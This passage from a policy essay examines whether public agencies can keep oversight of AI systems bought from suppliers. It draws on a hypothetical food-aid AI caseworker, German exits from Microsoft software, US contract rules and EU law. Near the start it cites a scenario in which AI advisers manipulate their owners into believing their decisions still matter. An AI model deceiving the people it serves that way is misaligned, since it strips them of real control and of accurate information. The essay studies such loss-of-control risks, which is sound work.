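That could happen if the five conditions applied to the supplier. Suppose one company's AI caseworker decides 1,000 applications a day in each of 50 states. Reading all 50,000 at five minutes each would take nearly 600 reviewers. The company would be tempted to have AI check the decisions instead, and a rival that spent less on checking could charge less. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Christiano imagines investors who own highly profitable companies but whose AI advisers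 manipulate them into thinking their decisions matter.

Both replies are extrapolations. A supplier has better access to its system than any agency does, and usually has more people who understand it. It can also test a new version once for all 50 states. At the end of 2026, the worry that agencies will lose control to suppliers is better supported than the worry that suppliers will then lose control to their own systems. Whether suppliers do depends on how much of their checking they automate and how well the automated checks work.

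### Societies may notice and resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led people to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly, because countries differ in their laws and institutions.

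Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI strongly enough to change its course. This could happen before the technology arrives, so a forecast of lost control could lead people to prevent it.

His criticism is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check. They argue that the connections between these systems can also spread the damage, as when companies use their profits to influence the rules meant to restrain them. Christiano also expects popular pressure for reform, but thinks that much of it will be badly aimed and that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI,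 and that a gradual decline could last a long time before unrest interrupts it.

People are more likely to resist a public purchase when they can see its effects. Residents of Arkansas noticed when they lost hours of care, but council members in New Orleans had never heard of the police software. The food-aid agency would go from 60 caseworkers to 20 without dismissing anyone, so no group of workers would have an obvious reason to strike. Jedlička's examples mostly concern people who could see a threat to their livelihoods, so they give less reason to expect a protest over shorter logs or a missing right to test.

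### Organisations change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what the technology can do. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). On this view, a benefits agency with old records and a long security review will hand over its work to AI more slowly than forecast, and officials would have years to notice and correct problems.

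Slowness is less reassuring if it delays oversight more than buying. An agency can order an assistant through OneGov without holding its own tender, but to oversee it, the agency still has to find scarce technical specialists and get a budget for them. The number of federal AI contracts grew about 3.7 times between 2022 and 2026. If the number of staff who check AI systems had grown by 10 percent a year, each would have had about two and a half times as many contracts to cover in 2026 as in 2022.

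Kapoor and colleagues think institutions need serious reform, and they don't suggest waiting for institutions to protect people by themselves. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones, which gives some support to Christiano's first scenario. If agencies start by automating the work they can easily verify, they will hand over the measurable part while the rest still needs people they may have stopped training.

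### Controlling the outcome without controlling the AI

The last objection is that control over AI systems is the wrong thing to worry about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. People mostly care about things like food, shelter and friendship, which they could still get if they lost control over a particular AI system.

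To be in control in this sense, a state must be able to set and change its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the goals of its parts must fit together well enough.

A state that doesn't understand its AI caseworker could still protect its main goal, which is that eligible families eat. Suppose it pays $200 to every rejected applicant who appeals, while a person reviews the case. With 50 appeals a day and 250 working days a year, this costs $2.5 million a year. The payments reduce the damage the system can do, but they use up most of the $3.2 million a year the state saved by cutting caseworkers. Families who don't appeal get nothing, and the state must still employ people who can review the cases.

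Under the same definition, control is also easier to lose. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose some control through AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this can happen without the AI gaining control. A system that only disrupts the food-aid programme could be enough. Emergency payments protect only the goal the state has already chosen. If legislators raise the income limit for food aid and nobody can make the system apply the new limit, the state can no longer change its goal, even though rejected families still receive their $200.

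## How far the loss can be undone

A state that can't make its AI caseworker apply a new income limit could replace the system or go back to deciding applications by hand. Premise 6 is that neither will be easy by then. The difficulty depends on how much leaving the system costs, how long it takes, and whether anyone still knows how to do the work, and a loss that is easy to undo by one of these measures can be impossible to undo by another.

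Suppose the food-aid agency wants to get back to 60 caseworkers who can decide applications by hand. Training a recruit costs $30,000. Anyone who knows the work can train one recruit a year, and each recruit can train someone else the year after.

| Caseworkers who still know the work | Recruits needed | Cost of training | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | $600,000 | 1 year |
| 20 | 40 | $1.2 million | 2 years |
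| 5 | 55 | $1.65 million | 4 years |
| 1 | 59 | $1.77 million | 6 years |
| 0 | 60 | – | Never, without outside help |

An agency that waits until it has one expert left pays about 50% more to rebuild its expertise than one that acts with twenty, and rebuilding takes three times as long. Once the last expert retires, the agency can't train replacements on its own, whatever its budget. It could borrow trainers from a neighbouring state, unless that state bought the same product and made the same savings. Good manuals and old case files would also help, so the loss may not be permanent for work that was documented.

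Caseworkers can still read the agency's old files themselves, so the obstacle to regaining control over the tool that summarises them is the $300,000 cost of moving the archive.

Public bodies other than the Pentagon have rarely tried to stop using an AI system on a large scale. Two German administrations have tried to leave Microsoft's office software, and their experience gives some idea of how much such a move costs and how long it takes.

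### Munich leaves Microsoft and comes back

Munich decided in 2003 to move its computers from Windows to Linux, an open-source operating system. Jähne (2024), who managed the project's software releases, writes in *Late Lessons Learned LiMux* that the project really started in 2006 and was completed in 2013. By Jähne's count, the city had about 15,000 PCs at more than 50 sites, over 20 separate organisations and 1,000 IT staff. Few buyers of an AI caseworker would have that many technical staff to help them replace it.

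The cost of the move is disputed. In 2012 the city put it at less than €23 million, compared with just over €34 million for Windows and Microsoft Office, as Kehrer (2012) reported in *Linux brings over €10 million savings for Munich*. About €22 million of each total was for costs such as staff and training, which the city assumed would be the same either way. Its comparison therefore didn't account for any extra time people needed to learn an unfamiliar system.

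HP's study for Microsoft put the cost of Munich's Linux project at €60.6 million and the Microsoft alternative at €17 million, according to Linux Today's *No Microsoft, open source software really is cheaper, insists Munich*. But HP priced an upgrade to Windows XP, which was about a decade old by then, while the city had assumed Windows 7. HP's and the city's estimates of the Linux project's cost differ by a factor of more than two and a half, and each came from a party to the argument.

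In 2017 Munich's council voted to go back to Windows. Silicon UK reports a price of €49.3 million for 29,000 Windows 10 desktops, within an IT overhaul of €89 million. The items it lists add up to about €89 million. A third of that is for software licences, and most of the rest is for staff, consultants, internal IT services, testing and training. Leaving the city's own software was also difficult, because staff had built thousands of document templates in it.

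The city seems to have returned mainly for political reasons. A new mayor had taken office in 2014, and his coalition outvoted the Greens and two smaller parties. The city's IT chief had said earlier in 2017 that the city had no compelling technical reason to return. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for open-source software, argued that the city's problems were organisational and that a new operating system would not solve them.

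According to Monitor's *München si vsakih nekaj let premisli*, a Slovenian report, Munich's politics shifted back in favour of open source in 2020, but the city did not finish moving to Microsoft Office until 2023. It therefore spent three years completing a move that its own policy no longer supported. The city is now replacing its VMware software, which lets one machine do the work of several, and expects to save €1 million a year. In *Talk more politics*, Bovenizer (2026) quotes the city's digital chief, Laura Dornheim, as saying that its procurement rules make open source the default "whenever possible".

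Munich elects its council every six years, and each move took about that long or longer. Councillors who start an exit can't count on being in office to finish it, and their successors may have to keep funding it even if they don't share its aim.

### Schleswig-Holstein leaves in stages

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, is replacing software from Microsoft and other large technology companies on 60,000 computers, according to Niemeyer's *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (2026). It is doing so one product at a time. In 2024 it planned to finish moving its email by September 2025, but its telephones only by 2029 because some phone contracts still had years to run. It had no date for replacing the directory service, which controls who can log in to what.

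*So viele der Beschäftigten sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports that the email switch happened in early October 2025, almost on schedule. The state moved about 41,500 mailboxes and recorded around 2,000 incidents, or about one for every twenty mailboxes. In the first eight months of that year, staff whose job was to help colleagues adjust worked more than 16,000 hours, roughly equivalent to fourteen full-time employees.

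The state expected to save over €15 million on licences in 2026 and to spend €9 million on the conversion that year, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. At that rate, the savings would cover the year's investment in about seven months. But the €9 million excludes earlier spending, and neither figure includes employees' lost time. If 30,000 employees each lost ten minutes a week for 45 weeks a year, at €40 an hour, that would cost another €9 million a year.

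By late 2025 almost 80 percent of workplaces outside the tax administration used LibreOffice, an open-source alternative to Microsoft Office. The rest depended on specialised applications that needed Word or Excel. Kianusch Stender, an opposition member of the state parliament, said that far fewer than 80 percent of employees could work properly with the new programs. A liberal member complained that the replacement for Microsoft's note-taking program lacked functions, often with no date for a fix (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“* (2025)). ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports that 49 percent of state employees rated the change positively in a study a year after the email switch. Some of the rest may have had no strong opinion.

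The work is far from finished. heise online (2026) reported in September that the state chancellery had gone first, moving just over 200 employees from Windows to Linux. Deutschlandfunk's *Microsoft-Ausfall zeigt Risiken digitaler Abhängigkeit* (2026) describes the state as now using only open source, which overstates its progress. The digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, told the broadcaster after a Microsoft outage in November that IT is critical infrastructure.

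| Exit | Cost | Time | Could staff still do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich to Linux | Under €23 million (city) or €60.6 million (HP) | 2003–2013 | Yes |
| Munich back to Microsoft | €49.3 million for Windows, within an €89 million overhaul | 2017–2023 | Yes |
| Schleswig-Holstein | €9 million in 2026 alone | 2024 to at least 2029 | Yes |
| Pentagon from Claude | Not public | About seven months | Yes, more slowly |

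The last column shows why all four exits are poor tests of the hardest part of premise 6. Munich's clerks wrote letters throughout and changed only the program they used. An agency whose AI caseworker makes the decisions would also have to rebuild its own ability to make them. These cases suggest that governments can leave a supplier if they accept years of work and some complaints, but provide no evidence about recovering a lost skill.

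Exits may also get cheaper as more governments attempt them. Munich began its exit when Linux on office computers seemed exotic, while Bavaria is now cooperating with Schleswig-Holstein on its own departure from Microsoft, according to Abendzeitung's *Der Freistaat Bayern geht den nächsten Schritt weg von Microsoft* (2026). If a missing function costs €1 million to build, two states can pay €500,000 each, and a third can use it for free. Arthur's mechanism then favours the alternative, because each departure makes it more attractive to the next buyer.

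### Rules about what a contract must contain

A government can also try to preserve its ability to change vendors from the start. In its 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" (quoted by Federal Budget IQ). The memo also stops suppliers from using non-public government data to train public AI models, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. This protects confidential records and keeps an incumbent vendor from using an agency's caseload to improve its own public models in ways that rivals can't match.

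The memo does more for the ability to intervene than for the other two parts of oversight capacity. An agency with portable data can leave its supplier, and one with the right to an earlier version can undo a bad update. Regular tests on data the supplier hasn't seen would also help an agency see errors. But specialists who could judge the results are scarce, and the memo can't supply them.

It also came too late for many contracts. According to Mondaq, it applies to tenders issued after 1 October 2025. Extensions of older contracts must also comply, but an agency that signed a five-year contract in September 2025, with no extension due before it ends, might not get the new terms until 2030.

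In June 2026, GSA proposed a stricter approach, a standard AI contract clause that would require suppliers to disclose the steps a system took between receiving a request and giving an answer. From such a record, the food-aid agency might learn that the AI caseworker never opened an applicant's second wage slip. That would restore some of the agency's ability to see what the system does, which the memo does less to protect.

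More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft. Many concern "flowdown", the requirement that a contractor pass its duties on to its own suppliers. Suppose a contractor builds an AI caseworker on an open-weight model that it downloaded for free. The publisher has no contract with the government and may never see government data, so it has no reason to accept any duties. Nvidia warned that the clause would therefore exclude open models from government contracts. Palantir objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

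These companies have money at stake, since Palantir sells a platform that runs other companies' models and Nvidia sells the chips that models run on. The objection about open models is still sound, because an agency that holds a copy of a model can test it as often as it likes and keep running it if the publisher disappears. A clause meant to improve oversight could therefore rule out the products that are easiest to keep and test. More than 230 companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter arguing that open models help users avoid lock-in.

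Palantir's objection is weaker from the agency's side, because if neither the platform company nor the model's publisher has to answer for a wrong rejection, the agency has nobody to ask about it. GSA could divide the duties according to what each party controls. The platform company would record which model version ran and which documents it read, and the agency would test the model. A coalition of contractors says its members can't force model makers to disclose intermediate steps, but the contractors can at least log what passes through their own software.

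Some companies also warned that they might seek government work outside GSA. Agencies could then buy the same products without the clause.

### A second supplier, and cheaper exits

After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon called for two qualified sources, meaning two suppliers whose products have already passed its checks. Having a second source mainly shortens the wait for a replacement. When the food-aid agency's supplier disappeared without notice, replacing the product took 60 working days and left 45,000 applications waiting. If a second product had already been approved and connected, and switching had taken five days, 3,750 would have been waiting. The agency would have had to pay for a second security review and a second set of connections, which it would have hoped never to need.

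A second supplier gives the agency a choice, but it doesn't show whether either system is right. Suppose two closed systems each get 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and 25 of those errors are the same. The systems then disagree on 50 applications, with one of them wrong each time. If nobody at the agency can tell which, and it picks at random, it gets about 25 of the 50 wrong. Adding the 25 shared errors makes about 50, the same as with one system.

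Comparing the two systems would show caseworkers the 50 disputed applications, and if they could decide those correctly, the number of errors would halve to 25. Those 25 would still go unnoticed because both systems make them, and a third closed system would reveal only the ones it didn't share. An agency might find more errors with one system it can inspect than with two closed ones.

Nor will the threat to leave win the agency a right to inspect either system, unless its tender rewards one.

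The EU's Data Act tries to make leaving a cloud service cheaper for every customer, and it probably covers many AI products that run in the supplier's cloud. The Act has applied since September 2025. Until January 2027, a supplier may charge a departing customer only its own costs for the switch, and after that it may charge nothing. A contract may require no more than two months' notice. The move should then normally take no more than 30 days, though the supplier can have up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can also extend the period once to suit its own needs. The supplier has to keep the service running during the move.

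These rules go further than the voluntary commitments the UK accepted from cloud companies, but switching charges are usually a small part of the cost of switching. Munich's overhaul money went on licences for the new software and on labour, so a ban on exit fees would have saved the city little or nothing. The Act protects customers who choose to leave, but it would do much less for someone like the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, who lost his email account because of sanctions. It also doesn't help customers see or judge what a system does before they decide whether to leave.

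### What no single buyer could obtain

An ordinary customer can't buy some kinds of access. Even if the food-aid agency offered twice the price, a model company could still refuse to let it examine how the company trains and tests its models. If the company did agree, the cost would be hard for one agency to justify, just as Microsoft's premium log was worth far more to 22 organisations together than to any one of them.

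A regulator can demand that access on everyone's behalf. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The Commission can require access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to examine it. It can use these powers only if it has people with the skill to do so.

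The Commission's power over general-purpose models does not extend to the decisions that an agency makes with them. Even if a model passed every test the Commission ran, an AI caseworker could still reject applicants with irregular wages because of how the supplier built it around the model. The agency would still have to check its own cases, but it would at least know that somebody had examined the model, which it couldn't do itself.

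Two companies have also voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

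These assessors can see things that no customer can and have the expertise to judge them, which seems to put them in a better position than the assessors Microsoft hired for GCC High. But unlike bank examiners, they don't work for a regulator that can order the company to change. METR's staff can only report what they find, and they are inside because the company agreed to it.

Even short delays and small redactions can matter to a buyer. In the earlier example, an update let 31 wrong decisions a day reach families instead of 14. If assessors discovered the cause and the company asked them to wait 60 working days before publishing, another 1,020 families would get a wrong decision in the meantime. Some delays have good reasons, such as allowing time to fix a flaw that criminals could exploit. The company could warn its customers privately, but the published terms don't guarantee that it will.

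An agency benefits from this work only if it reads the reports and acts on them. The assessors do the most expensive part of the evaluation once for everyone, which especially helps small buyers. A county with no technical staff could refuse to buy any model that lacks a recent independent report.

### What caution costs

Every remedy that makes an agency wait also harms people. Suppose the food-aid agency receives 1,000 applications a day and its caseworkers can decide 950. If negotiating better terms delays the AI caseworker by a year, another 12,500 families will be waiting by the end of that year. An official who insists on stricter terms should count these families as well as those a badly supervised system would reject.

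Caution can also leave an agency with a weaker product. Suppose staff can correct 61 percent of an inspectable system's errors but only 22 percent of a closed system's. If the inspectable system makes 50 errors a day, about 20 reach families. If the closed system makes 40, about 31 reach them, so the less accurate system serves families better. But if the closed system made only 20 errors, about 16 would reach families. With these correction rates, the closed system is better if it makes fewer than half as many errors. If closed models improve faster than open ones, a rule against them could harm the people it was meant to protect.

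Strict review can even create dependence, as when slow approvals helped leave the Pentagon with only Claude. A rule that only the largest suppliers can afford to follow could make civilian agencies similarly dependent.

These costs support an argument for waiting. Tools for testing and understanding AI are improving, and so is AI that writes software. An agent that can convert thousands of document templates might have reduced a large part of Munich's return to Microsoft to a few weeks' work. If leaving a supplier keeps getting cheaper, a government that pays a lot today to avoid lock-in may be protecting itself against a problem that will soon be small. Carl Shulman's objection to Christiano applies similar reasoning to AI as a whole. Rules written now could also keep today's methods in use after better ones exist. For example, a clause requiring a record of every intermediate step might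 produce millions of pages that nobody reads, when a better test would have answered the question in an afternoon.

The argument for waiting is strong when money can repair the loss later, but weak when the loss gets harder to repair with time. An agency that puts off converting its records can pay to do it in three years, probably for less. By contrast, if the food-aid agency waits while its experts fall from twenty to five, rebuilding will take four years instead of two, and better software may not shorten that much. A ten-year contract on bad terms also runs for ten years, however good the tools become. This suggests that agencies should be strict about trained staff, contract length and the right to leave, and more relaxed about technical methods that are likely to improve.

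Even keeping staff can cost more than it is worth. Suppose the agency could retain 15 extra caseworkers for three years, at a cost of $3.6 million, in case the AI system fails. If it fails badly during that time, they would prevent $20 million of harm, so they are worth keeping if the chance of such a failure is above 18 percent. A director who trusts the product and expects better tools within three years could in good faith estimate a lower chance and let the caseworkers go.

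But families who went without food aid would bear most of the $20 million. If only $4 million of it came out of the agency's budget, a director who counted just that amount would not keep the caseworkers unless the chance of failure were above 90 percent.
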